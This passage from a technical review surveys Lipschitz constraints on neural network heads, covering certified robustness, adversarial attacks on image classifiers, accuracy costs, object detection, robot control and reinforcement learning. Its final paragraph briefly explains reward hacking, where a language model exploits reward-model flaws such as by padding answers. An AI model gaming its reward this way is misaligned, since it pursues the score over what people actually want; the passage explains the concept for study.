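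The second possibility is plausible because Khan and colleagues attacked the linear heads through one loss function and the prototype head through another. On Imagenette with penalised features, the prototype head was clearly the most accurate under strong FGSM attacks, but the support vector machine was the most accurate under PGD while accuracy was still substantial. PGD takes more steps than FGSM, so the prototype head may have led under FGSM only because the first gradient was misleading. Rewriting the prototype head as a linear layer would allow the same attack on all three heads.

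Khan and colleagues report making a related mistake in early experiments. They included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack was designed to increase, which made the network look much more robust than it was.

### Certificates from Gaussian features

In *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces*, Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues (2026) replaced the linear head with one that fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features. A class's score rises as h gets closer to the class mean, measured relative to the class's spread in each direction, and is adjusted for the overall size of that spread and for how common the class is. The scores are quadratic in h, so their slopes can grow without limit and the head generally has no global Lipschitz constant.

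It still has a certificate. Let m be the winner's lead over the runner-up. As the features move by a distance r, the lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2cr + ar², where c comes from the slope of the gap at h and a from its curvature. Setting this equal to m and solving for r gives a safe distance of

m / (√(c² + am) + c).

If all classes are equally common and each spreads one unit in every direction, the head picks the class with the nearest mean. With the means at the three prototypes above and h = (1, 0), m is 3, c is √3 and a is 0, so the formula again gives a distance of 0.87. If a were 1, the distance would fall to 0.72.

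Emmanouilidis and colleagues convert a radius in feature space to one in pixel space by dividing it by the local Lipschitz constant of the feature map, a pre-trained image encoder that they fine-tuned to make its features more Gaussian. On CIFAR-10 they report 90.1% clean accuracy, and certified accuracy of 84.5%, 78.2% and 40.5% at radii of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The best earlier results in their comparison were 81.0%, 60.2% and 39.5%, from different methods. On ImageNet they report 45.7% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 67.0% for the best method, which uses a diffusion model and took about 13 times as long per image.

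These numbers don meet the definition of certified accuracy used so far, because Emmanouilidis and colleagues estimate the encoder's local constant with CLEVER. CLEVER takes the steepest slope it can estimate from a sample of slopes near the image, so it can underestimate the constant and make the radius too large. The numbers are better read as estimates of robustness, and comparing them with proven or statistically guaranteed radii favors the new method.

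They also prove that certified accuracy degrades gradually when the features are not exactly Gaussian. If the KL divergence (a measure of how far the true feature distribution is from the fitted one) is at most ε, certified accuracy is at most √(ε/2) lower than under the fitted distribution. This bound is 10 percentage points at ε = 0.02 and 100 at ε = 2, so the theorem is useful only when the fit is very good. The theorem also doesn't correct for error in the estimated Lipschitz constant.

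We can't tell from the results how much the Gaussian head contributes. Emmanouilidis and colleagues adapted FARE-4, an encoder that had already been adversarially fine-tuned, and their benchmark tables don't include results for an ordinary linear head on the same features.

### An attack on a constrained head

None of these five studies tests a network constrained only at the head against an adaptive white-box attack, meaning one designed around the defence. Schäfer and colleagues have the pair of heads needed for such a test but use transferred attacks. Khan and colleagues use white-box attacks on networks with constrained features.

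A suitable experiment would freeze one backbone, train a constrained and an unconstrained head on it, and search for the smallest change to the image that makes each head misclassify it. Without freezing, the features could grow to offset the constrained head's smaller norm. Adding a third head would also help. It would be a copy of the unconstrained head, with weights and biases scaled by the same factor to match the constrained head's spectral norm. This scaling leaves the decision boundaries unchanged, so if the third head and the constrained head differ in true adversarial distance, the difference must come from how the constraint changed training.

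The attack would have to work regardless of the scale of the logits. If the correct logit exceeds the others by 120, softmax gives the other classes probabilities of around 10⁻⁵², which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the usual loss then vanishes, and an attack that relies on it fails even if a decision boundary is close. For this reason alone, an unconstrained head with large logits could look more robust than a constrained one. For a Bayesian head, the attacker would also need to average gradients over many draws of the weights, since the gradient from a single draw may point in a direction that doesn't change the averaged prediction enough to cause an error.

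## What the constraint costs in classification accuracy

Networks with a Lipschitz constraint usually classify fewer unaltered images correctly than ordinary networks do. Constraining the head can lower accuracy by fixing the angles between the class vectors or by keeping the logits too small for the usual training loss. But most published networks constrain every layer, and the constraints on the other layers probably account for most of the drop in accuracy.

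### Perpendicular class vectors

An orthogonal head keeps its class vectors perpendicular and of length 1, and Singla and colleagues argue that this hampers training. A training step can't lengthen a class's vector to raise its logit, so it has to turn the vector instead. The other vectors must then turn to stay perpendicular, so learning about one class partly undoes what the network has learned about the others. The problem should grow with the number of classes.

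The argument is slightly too strong, because a head with more features than classes always has spare directions in which a class vector can turn without disturbing the others. For example, (1, 0, 0) can turn towards (0, 0, 1) without disturbing (0, 1, 0). But a training step turns a class vector towards or away from the features of the current images, which usually overlap with other class vectors, so most steps will disturb some of them.

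They compared their row-normalised head, which fixes the length of each class vector but not its direction, with an orthogonal head. They tested both in eight convolutional networks of 5 to 40 layers, in which all the other layers were orthogonal. The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs like those in CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. The certified radius is 36/255.

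| Layers | Clean, orthogonal head (%) | Clean, row-normalised head (%) | Certified, orthogonal head (%) | Certified, row-normalised head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.71 | 45.86 | 27.86 | 31.93 |
| 15 | 42.92 | 47.72 | 28.81 | 33.52 |
| 25 | 43.37 | 46.32 | 28.59 | 32.87 |
| 35 | 42.42 | 45.22 | 28.34 | 32.10 |
| 40 | 41.84 | 42.94 | 28.00 | 29.71 |

On CIFAR-100, both accuracies rose at every depth. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy changed by between −0.34 and +1.30 points in the seven networks with up to 35 layers, and Singla and colleagues report no significant gain. The 40-layer network gained 2.40 points, the largest gain on CIFAR-10, but it had the smallest gain on CIFAR-100, which suggests that results at this depth vary by a few points for other reasons. The paper gives no spread over repeated runs. Still, the gains at all eight depths on CIFAR-100 are good evidence that an orthogonal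 head lowers accuracy when there are many classes.

The reason may not be the one Singla and colleagues give, because an orthogonal head loses nothing if all the classes are equally different from one another. Subtracting the average of a set of perpendicular class vectors from each vector leaves them evenly spaced, like those of the three-class head, without changing any decision. With features of length 1 and k classes, both kinds of head can place every class at a distance of √(k/(2(k − 1))) from the nearest point where it ties with another class, which is 0.87 for three classes and 0.71 for 100.

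Some real classes are more alike than others. In the head for dogs and cars, the boundary between the two breeds is at right angles to the boundary between the first breed and the first make of car. In an orthogonal head, any two boundaries of the same class meet at 60 degrees. The feature map could rearrange the features to suit those angles, but if its Lipschitz constant is 1, it can't stretch any distances to do so.

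Freezing an orthogonal head at its starting values could separate the two explanations, because the class vectors would stay perpendicular but no longer disturb one another during training.

Later networks have used the row-normalised head. Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025) report in *LIPSHIFT* that it made LiResNet, a residual network from 2023, more robust. They also used it in their own network, LipShiFT, a modified vision transformer that replaces attention with a simpler operation that shifts some of each image patch's features to neighbouring patches. Their main results don't include LipShiFT with a different head, so they add little to the evidence for the row-normalised head.

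The rest of the network also affects accuracy. LiResNet and LipShiFT have the same type of head and 49 million parameters each, and both were trained on CIFAR-10 with extra images from a generative model. LiResNet reached 82.1% clean accuracy and 70.0% certified accuracy at radius 36/255, while LipShiFT reached 73.6% and 65.2%.

LipShiFT's certified figures may also be too high because of how Menon and colleagues account for dropout, which sets random features to zero during training. When they compute certificates, they multiply the network's Lipschitz constant by one minus the dropout rate. This is correct only if the network shrinks its features by the same factor at test time, as in the original form of dropout. They used PyTorch, whose standard dropout instead enlarges the surviving features during training and does nothing at test time. Unless their code changes this behavior, their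 radii are too large, by 11% at a dropout rate of 0.1 and by a factor of 2.5 at 0.6. Certified accuracy in their tests was highest at 0.6, which they attribute to this adjustment of the Lipschitz constant.

### A floor under the training loss

An ordinary network can push the usual training loss, called cross-entropy, towards zero by enlarging its logits. A constrained head may be unable to.

Suppose that every class vector has length 1, every feature vector has length at most 1, and b = 0. Each logit then lies between −1 and 1, so no margin exceeds 2. In the best case, the correct logit is 1 and all the others are −1. With k classes, the loss is then

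ln(1 + (k − 1) · e⁻²),

which is 0.80 for 10 classes and 4.91 for 1,000.

Even this isn't possible for every class at once, because each class vector would have to point in the opposite direction to all the others. If the classes are equally common, the average loss is lowest when the class vectors are evenly spaced and each image's features point along the vector for its class. With k classes, the correct logit is then 1, the others are −1/(k − 1), and the margin is k/(k − 1).

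| Classes | Temperature | Lowest loss for one image | Lowest average loss | Loss from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.80 | 1.38 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.91 | 5.91 | 6.91 |
| 10 | 0.1 | below 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 2.30 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | below 0.00001 | 0.04 | 6.91 |

With 1,000 classes and no temperature, a flawless classifier gives the correct class a probability of only 0.3%, and its loss is 1.0 lower than that of guessing. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 0.1 multiplies every margin by 10, which brings the lowest achievable loss close to zero.

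These figures apply when the network normalises its features to length 1. Without normalisation, a feature map with Lipschitz constant 1 imposes a similar but looser limit, because the features of two images can't be further apart than the images are.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T has the same effect as multiplying the output of a normalised head by a scale factor s = 1/T. Training at temperature 0.1 with a Lipschitz constant of 1 is therefore the same problem as training at temperature 1 with a constant of 10. The certificate is the same in both cases because the margin and the constant grow by the same factor.

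### Why temperature changes the trained network

Rescaling a trained head doesn't change its decisions, but the temperature used during training affects which images have the most influence. Suppose a two-class network produces a single score, positive for class A and negative for class B. Each image's weight in the gradient of the loss is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct class. At temperature 1, an image with a score of size 1 on the correct side has a weight of 0.27, and an image equally far on the wrong side has a weight of 0.73. At temperature 0.1, the weights are 0.00005 and 0.99995. Training at the higher temperature therefore does much more to enlarge the margins of images that are already correct, while training at the lower one is driven almost entirely by errors and close calls.

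The Lipschitz constraint can change which classifier is optimal. Suppose nine training images of class A lie at one point and one image of class B lies 0.5 away. The score has Lipschitz constant 1, so it can differ by at most 0.5 between the two points.

| Temperature in training | Best score for the nine A images | Best score for the B image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.26 | 1.76 | 90% |
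| 0.1 | 0.37 | −0.13 | 100% |

At temperature 1, the lowest loss comes from misclassifying the B image to give the nine A images higher scores. Dividing those scores by 0.1 afterwards gives 22.6 and 17.6, and the B image is still misclassified. However, the solution at temperature 1 is more robust on the nine A images. For a single score with Lipschitz constant 1, the certified radius is the size of the score, so these images have a radius of 2.26 instead of 0.37.

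In 2022, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, in *Pay attention to your loss*, showed a similar effect with a trained network. Each of their two classes had a large cluster containing 90% of its examples and a small one containing the rest. At high temperatures, the network treated the small clusters as noise and ignored them, while at low temperatures it fitted them. (Their parameter τ multiplies the logits, so a high τ means a low temperature.)

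Training the temperature would remove the limit, just as freely training a scale factor would, because training would keep lowering the temperature. Béthune and colleagues prove the corresponding result for ordinary networks, whose Lipschitz constant grows without bound as training drives cross-entropy to zero. They therefore describe ordinary training as roughly equivalent to training a constrained network at a temperature approaching zero.

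This may also explain why Singla and colleagues' certificates shrank when they left the class vectors free to grow. Long class vectors act like a low temperature, so training does little to move a boundary further from an image that is already classified correctly. This is a more likely reason than the one they give, which is that long class vectors are further apart. Doubling all the class vectors doubles the gaps between logits as well as the distances between the vectors, so the pairwise certificate doesn't change.

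### What constrained networks can represent

Béthune and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant of 1 doesn't limit which decisions a network can make. If a network has a finite Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a network with constant 1 that makes the same decisions.

They also give a direct construction for two classes, in which the score is the distance from x to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Moving x changes this signed distance by at most the distance moved, so the score has Lipschitz constant 1 however intricate the boundary is. It also gives the largest possible certificate, because its absolute value equals the distance an attacker must move x to reach the boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that any other score with constant 1 underestimates this distance if it grows more slowly between the boundary and x. Béthune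 and colleagues prove that a network with constant 1 can separate the two classes without error if they are some distance apart.

Their experiments support the claim that such networks have enough capacity. They trained one to fit the signed distance to a nearly fractal, snowflake-shaped curve. Another reached 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with randomly assigned labels, which is possible only by memorising the images.

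Ordinary training may still fail to find an accurate network. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a margin of 10 on some image and a Lipschitz constant of ten million, the order of magnitude of the upper bound in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*. Dividing its logits by that constant leaves a margin of one millionth. At temperature 1, softmax would give the top two classes nearly equal probabilities. Accuracy would not change, but the loss would be close to that of guessing, so training would move toward a less accurate network with larger margins.

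Béthune and colleagues conclude that the default temperature of 1 partly explains the poor reputation of these networks. When they tuned the loss for clean accuracy, a small convolutional network with Lipschitz constant 1 reached 88.2% on CIFAR-10 validation images. It used no residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout, and the networks in this comparison had 0.4 million parameters.

Despite this result, there is still a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Across networks trained with three loss functions and many settings, higher clean accuracy always came with lower robust accuracy beyond a certain point. At the opposite extreme, as the temperature rises, the loss comes to depend only on the average score on the correct side, with errors counted as negative. The classifier that maximises this average can have an error rate close to 50%, even when the classes don't overlap.

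When only the head is constrained, the accuracy lost because of the logits' scale is probably the easiest to avoid. A suitable temperature removes the floor, and one can choose it on validation data by weighing clean accuracy against the relevant measure of robustness.

### Networks with every layer constrained

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the highest accuracies for networks in which every layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Instead of convolutions, LipNeXt uses orthogonal matrices to mix the features at each position, and shifts to pass information between positions by moving some of the features one position up, down, left or right. If the image wraps around at its edges, a shift preserves the distance between any two inputs. Hu and colleagues prove that, among convolutions that treat each feature separately, only shifts (with or without a change of sign) have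 this property.

Earlier methods compute an orthogonal matrix from an unconstrained one at every training step, which is slow for large networks. LipNeXt instead makes small updates that keep each matrix almost orthogonal, then replaces it with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data. This made it practical to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

The table compares LipNeXt with BRONet, a 2025 network by Lai and colleagues that builds its orthogonal convolutions from matrices called block reflectors. All the figures come from Hu and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

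| Training data | Network | Parameters | Clean (%) | Certified at 36/255 (%) | Certified at 108/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | BRONet | 68 million | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 and generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
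| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68 million | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 256 million | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |
| CIFAR-100 and generated images | LipNeXt | 512 million | 63.6 | 55.2 | 28.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | BRONet | 75 million | 41.2 | 29.0 | 12.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | LipNeXt | 256 million | 45.5 | 35.0 | 18.0 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | not given |
| ImageNet and generated images | BRONet | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not given |
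| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | not given |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size, so its advantage is that it can be scaled up this far. At similar sizes on CIFAR-10, the two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, and LipNeXt is 0.6 points ahead in certified accuracy at the smallest radius. On ImageNet, BRONet with generated images comes within half a point of LipNeXt's certified accuracy with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

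On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracy of Lipschitz-constrained networks is close to that of ordinary networks. An unconstrained ResNet-18 tested by Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues reached 94.8%, though without hundreds of millions of parameters or generated images. On ImageNet, where ordinary networks passed 75% years ago, the gap is still around 20 points.

None of this gap can be attributed to the head alone, because these comparisons constrain the whole network and don't vary the head. Singla and colleagues compared different heads, but all of them were constrained. Their results suggest that a badly chosen constraint on the head can lower accuracy by up to about five points with 100 classes and by little with ten, but don't show how much accuracy a row-normalised head loses compared with an unconstrained one.

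### Explaining the remaining gap

Loose Lipschitz bounds directly reduce certified accuracy, but they reduce clean accuracy only if training uses the bound and so requires larger margins than necessary.

Attacking the certified network gives an upper limit on the effect of loose bounds. For a 2024 version of LiResNet with orthogonal layers, Menon and colleagues list 87.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 82.3% under AutoAttack and 78.1% certified at radius 36/255. The network is therefore both correct and robust on between 78.1% and 82.3% of the images. Loose bounds account for at most 4.2 of the 8.9 points between clean and certified accuracy, and the network is correct but vulnerable to attack on at least 4.7% of the images.

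Loose Lipschitz bounds are probably a much bigger problem for transformers that keep attention. CertViT, a 2023 transformer with distance-based attention, reached 75.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 33.1% certified accuracy. On CIFAR-100, it reached 46.2% clean and 9.1% certified accuracy.

Difficulties in optimisation also reduce accuracy. During training, the gradient passes backwards through every layer, and a layer with Lipschitz constant 1 can at most preserve its length. If each of 40 layers shrinks the gradient by 10%, it reaches the first layer at about 1.5% of its original length. These networks therefore use orthogonal matrices, which preserve length. They also avoid ReLU, which discards part of the gradient, and use functions such as MaxMin, which preserves length by sorting the features in pairs.

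Deep constrained networks can still be hard to train. Singla and colleagues compared three kinds of orthogonal convolution on CIFAR-10, all with orthogonal heads. At 10 layers, clean accuracy was 76.5%, 74.5% and 74.3%. At 40 layers, it was 71.6%, 60.2% and 51.3%. In principle, the deeper networks could match the shallower ones if their extra layers did nothing. The constraint allows this, because a layer that leaves its input unchanged is orthogonal and applying MaxMin twice is the same as applying it once. Most of the accuracy lost at 40 layers must therefore be due to training rather than the constraint itself.

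Later training methods seem to have recovered much of the lost accuracy. The Cayley transform method, which gave 51.3%, reached 86.7% in a more recent comparison that Hu and colleagues cite, with a different architecture and generated images. All seven methods in that comparison scored between 85.4% and 87.2%. The method of enforcing the constraint now seems to matter much less than the architecture and the data.

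Larger networks also improve accuracy. Hu and colleagues trained 32-layer versions of LipNeXt on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Making the layers four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Increasing depth from 32 to 128 layers at a fixed width helped less, raising clean accuracy by 1.7 points and certified accuracy by 0.6. The gains from width suggest that the constraint does not reduce accuracy by a fixed amount.

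Extra training data helps most at large radii. Adding generated images to CIFAR-10 raised the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt's clean accuracy by 3.2 points, to 88.2%. Its certified accuracy rose by 6.0 points at radius 36/255 and by 11.6 points, to 54.9%, at radius 108/255. Without the extra images, quadrupling the network's size lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

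That casts doubt on Béthune and colleagues' claim that enormous networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can be trained without risking overfitting. They infer this from a bound they prove on how many training examples such a classifier needs in order to generalise with a given margin, because the bound doesn't depend on the network's size. The theorem can still be correct, since the number of examples it requires may be far larger than CIFAR-10's 50,000, but it doesn't rule out overfitting on datasets of that size.

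The last explanation is a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which clearly occurs in training. Singla and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards larger certified radii on correctly classified images. Increasing its weight from 0 to 1 lowered a five-layer network's clean accuracy on held-out CIFAR-10 images from 75.8% to 73.9%, and raised certified accuracy at 108/255 from 26.9% to 34.6%. Similarly, Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal network has only 71.6% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Hu and colleagues' table, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is 49.0%, higher than that of any LipNeXt trained without generated images.

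The target radius has an even larger effect on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt for certification at radius 1 instead of 36/255, its clean accuracy fell from 57.0% to 41.0%, and it certified 22.4% of the images at radius 1. The network and its Lipschitz constant were the same in both cases, so the 16-point drop comes from training for larger margins.

The images themselves probably account for little of this trade-off. Certification at radius ε requires only that images of different classes be more than 2ε apart. At radius 36/255, two CIFAR-10 images are too close only if they differ by an average of about 1.3 or less of the 255 brightness steps per colour value. The limit is about the same for ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels at a radius of 1. Two photographs of different objects are almost never that similar. Béthune and colleagues also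 cite evidence that the classes in CIFAR-10 are separable. An accurate classifier with these certificates therefore probably exists for almost all of the images, and the trade-off mostly reflects how hard it is to find one that also works on new images.

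## Heads that output numbers instead of classes

Halving every logit of a classifier leaves its decisions unchanged, but if a head predicts that the car ahead is 40 metres away, halving its weights and bias changes the prediction to 20 metres. A Lipschitz bound is also more informative for a head that outputs a number, because it directly limits how far the prediction can move and doesn't need to be compared with a margin.

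The simplest head of this kind computes a single number, w · h + b. Its matrix has only one row, so its spectral norm is just the length of w, and power iteration is unnecessary. That length is also the Frobenius norm, so weight decay and the spectral penalty have the same effect on this head. If the feature map has Lipschitz constant L_Φ, an input change of size ε moves the output by at most

‖w‖ · L_Φ · ε.

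With ‖w‖ = 0.5, L_Φ = 4 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by at most 0.2, so a prediction of 40 metres stays between 39.8 and 40.2 metres, whether or not the original prediction was correct.

The Lipschitz constant also depends on the units of the output. Predicting centimetres instead of metres multiplies ‖w‖ by 100, so a limit of 1 can be strict or lax depending on the unit. If a head outputs a position in metres and an angle in degrees, its spectral norm mixes the two units. The length of each row of W is then more informative, because it bounds how fast a single output can change.

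### The error that a low limit causes

Suppose the correct answer changes by 1 between two inputs that are 0.1 apart, and the network has Lipschitz constant 2. Its outputs at the two inputs can differ by at most 0.2. The two errors must make up the remaining 0.8, so at least one of them is 0.4 or more. In general, if the correct answers differ by Δ at inputs a distance r apart, a network with constant L has an error of at least

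(Δ − L · r)/2

on one of them. If the correct answers are 0 and 1, the network can do no better than 0.4 and 0.6. More data or a larger network can't reduce this error, which disappears only when L reaches 10.

A classifier with constant 2 can correctly put the same two inputs in different classes by scoring one 0.1 and the other −0.1. Both then have a certified radius of 0.05, the largest possible for inputs that close together. Béthune and colleagues' argument that a constant of 1 doesn't limit a classifier's decisions therefore doesn't extend to heads that output numbers.

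A cap on the head alone doesn't cause this error if training can move the feature vectors farther apart to compensate. If the feature map is frozen, the formula applies to the head, with ‖w‖ as L and the distance between the feature vectors as r.

The error can be desirable when the training data are noisy. If two nearly identical photographs have different recorded distances because someone misread an instrument, predicting a distance between them is probably better than reproducing both.

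### Object detection

An object detector outputs a class for each object and numbers for the box around it. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) constrains a detector called SSD, whose feature map describes the image at six scales. A class head scores possible objects at each location, and a box head outputs the numbers that place each box. The detector then discards low-scoring boxes and those that duplicate a better one.

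Lébé and colleagues made the convolutions in the feature map and the class head approximately orthogonal, with Lipschitz constant 1. They left the box head unconstrained because they consider how well Lipschitz networks can fit numbers an open question. They also tested a variant, SLipSSD, that multiplies each convolution's output by a factor based on the layer's size, which improves accuracy but raises the network's Lipschitz constant.

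The table gives mean average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones. A box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Pascal VOC has photographs of 20 kinds of object, KITTI has street scenes and LARD has runways seen from the air. The attacks could change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 3 on Pascal VOC and up to 1 on the others.

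| Dataset | Detector | Clean | Attack on class loss | Attack on box loss | Attack that hides objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | SSD | 78.7 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pascal VOC | SLipSSD | 65.1 | 7.4 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| Pascal VOC | LipSSD | 56.6 | 16.6 | 33.2 | 37.4 |
| KITTI | SSD | 79.8 | 22.9 | 27.5 | 32.7 |
| KITTI | SLipSSD | 80.0 | 53.8 | 63.8 | 76.3 |
| KITTI | LipSSD | 76.8 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 75.9 |
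| LARD | SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 16.0 |
| LARD | SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 24.4 |
| LARD | LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 47.7 |

LipSSD's clean precision is 22 points below SSD's on Pascal VOC, but only 3 points below on KITTI and 0.3 on LARD. The constraint may not account for all 22 points, since Lébé and colleagues couldn't start LipSSD from pre-trained weights. The attacks are also very small. The permitted change, spread evenly over an image, is about 1.5 of the 255 brightness steps per colour value on Pascal VOC and about 0.14 on the larger KITTI and LARD images.

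LipSSD was far more robust than SSD to the attack on the box loss, the most relevant attack here, even though nothing limited how much its box head could amplify a change in the features. The gain probably comes mainly from the features, but the constrained class head may have contributed, because precision also depends on the class scores.

The temperature experiments support this explanation. Lébé and colleagues trained several versions of SLipSSD with different temperatures in the class loss and no temperature in the box loss. Higher temperatures lowered clean precision and raised precision under the attack that hides objects, as expected from classification. The same trade-off appeared under the attack on the box loss, and they attribute this to changes in the features.

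They also combined SLipSSD with adversarial training, using attacks on the class and box losses, and then tested it with a change of length 5. Compared with an adversarially trained SSD, SLipSSD scored 3.6 and 1.4 points lower on the two attacks used in training, but 1.6 to 15.3 points higher on the four other attacks. Clean precision was 61.2, against 64.1 for SSD. The constraint therefore seems to help most against attacks not used in training.

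None of these experiments shows the effect of constraining the box head as well. The unavoidable error might be small for boxes, because moving an object usually changes many pixels. If a white square of 10 by 10 pixels moves one pixel to the right on a black background, 60 colour values change by 1, so the image changes by a Euclidean distance of √60, or about 7.7. Following the square exactly requires a slope of only 0.13 pixels per unit of image change. Fainter objects require a steeper slope, which would be 2.6 for a square with a twentieth of the contrast.

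LipSSD doesn't provide certificates. A certificate for a detector would have to cover the box positions and the step that removes duplicates, as well as the classes.

### Robot control

A robot's control network turns sensor readings into commands for its motors. In simulation the motors can respond instantly, so training may produce a network that changes its commands abruptly. Real motors can't follow such commands, and the robot vibrates. In *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025), Shin, Cha and colleagues tried to prevent this on TOCABI, a 1.8-metre, 100-kilogram humanoid robot. The network commands the torque at 12 leg joints 250 times a second.

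They applied spectral normalisation to every layer and multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor λ. Every other layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, up to the error of power iteration, so the whole network's constant is at most λ. With λ = 0.2, a change of length 0.1 in the sensor readings changes the commands by at most 0.02. Applying the factor to any other layer instead would give the same bound, so this is a limit on the whole network rather than on the head specifically.

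In simulation, the average change in torque between steps was 27.4 without a constraint. It fell to 21.3 with λ = 1, 19.5 with λ = 0.5 and 9.3 with λ = 0.2. With λ = 0.1, the robot failed to learn. Shin and colleagues suggest that a very low λ limits exploration too much. The network may also have been unable to react strongly enough to small tilts to keep the robot upright, which would be an example of the unavoidable error.

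With the unconstrained network, the real robot vibrated and couldn't walk. Shin and colleagues compared spectral normalisation (λ = 0.2) with reward terms that discourage abrupt movement and with a gradient penalty, which discourages steep slopes in the network's action probabilities at the states it visits in training. The table gives the average squared error between the commanded and actual velocities in five-second tests. The last column gives the error for a robot that stands still, calculated from the commands.

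| Command | Reward terms | Gradient penalty | Spectral normalisation | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk forward | 0.018 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.063 |
| Turn | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.015 | 0.160 |
| Walk and turn | 0.023 | 0.037 | 0.055 | 0.050 |

The robot followed commands least accurately with spectral normalisation in all three tests. When it had to walk and turn slowly at the same time, its error was slightly larger than it would have been if the robot had stood still. That comparison is a little unfair, because a walking robot's speed varies within each step.

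The motion was smoother with spectral normalisation in the first two tests, though, where it gave the smallest torque changes. In the third, torque changes were about equal to those with the gradient penalty. But the joints also moved 22% to 40% more slowly than with the gradient penalty, so part of the smoothness may come from moving less. Spectral normalisation had a clearer advantage in memory use, with training taking about 12 gigabytes compared with about 19 for the gradient penalty.

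### Estimates of future reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards such as points in a game. Many such programs include a value network, which estimates the total reward that will follow a given state and action. In *Spectral Normalisation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gogianu, Berariu and colleagues (2021) limited spectral norms in value networks trained on 54 Atari games. They got their best results by constraining the layer before the output and leaving the output layer free. This raised the median score of a program called C51 from 182% to 248% of a human player's. Rainbow, a more elaborate program built on C51, had reached 227%.

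Constraining every layer to a norm of 1 made performance worse. Gogianu and colleagues point out that the true values need not be smooth. In Pong, a move may lose the point when the ball is close to the paddle but have no effect one step earlier. The two screens look almost the same but their correct values are far apart, so a low Lipschitz constant forces a large error. In a small test with looser limits, constraining all the layers worked well.

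They argue that the benefit comes from better optimisation and has little to do with smoothness. They measured the steepest slope of each trained value network over 100,000 game states. Constraining some layers often made the network steeper than the unconstrained one while still improving its score, which is possible because the weights in the other layers can grow.

Gogianu and colleagues then reproduced the benefit without constraining the network. Dividing one layer's weights by its spectral norm σ, and scaling the bias terms that follow to match, divides the network's output by σ and so also scales its gradients. They divided only the gradients by the spectral norms, which matched spectral normalisation and sometimes beat it. Their optimiser, Adam, largely cancels any rescaling of the gradients, but it adds a small damping constant that matters more when gradients are small. Multiplying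 that constant by the spectral norms had a similar effect.

This is strong evidence against smoothness as the main cause, although the tests of these substitutes used simplified versions of four games, not the full Atari set. The benefit also nearly disappeared on Atari with a different optimiser, RMSProp.

Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021) also left the output layer unconstrained in *Towards Deeper Deep Reinforcement Learning with Spectral Normalization*. They studied agents in which one network chooses actions and learns from the gradients of a value network. Larger networks made those gradients explode, and applying spectral normalisation to every linear layer except the first and last made training stable. Because those two layers were unconstrained, the method did not bound the value estimates.

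A smaller constant has a more direct benefit when a program trains on simulated experience from its own learned model of the world. If the model's predicted state is off by a distance ε, the resulting error in the output of a value network with constant L is at most L · ε. But a small L makes it harder to fit the values. *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* (2023) examines this trade-off on a simulated pendulum. Raising the limit on L from 100 to 1,000 sharply reduced the fitting error. Higher limits barely changed it, but the error passed on from the model kept growing. The program performed best with limits between 1,000 and 4,000. These numbers depend on the scale of the rewards and states, so they don't carry over to other tasks.

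Limiting the spectral norms gave little improvement on three harder simulated tasks (Humanoid, Ant and Walker), but a local penalty worked much better. This method searches for the small change in a state that alters the value most, and penalizes the resulting difference in value. On Humanoid, it matched the performance of a program with seven learned models in about 60% as many environment steps. These results support Hein and Andriushchenko's objection to global Lipschitz constants.

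### Reward models

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that people prefer. They first train a reward model on pairs of responses, where a person has chosen the better one, and then train the language model to earn high rewards. The reward model is usually a language model with a linear head, which turns the features of a whole response into one number. The language model being trained can exploit flaws in this number, for example by padding its answers, which is called reward hacking.

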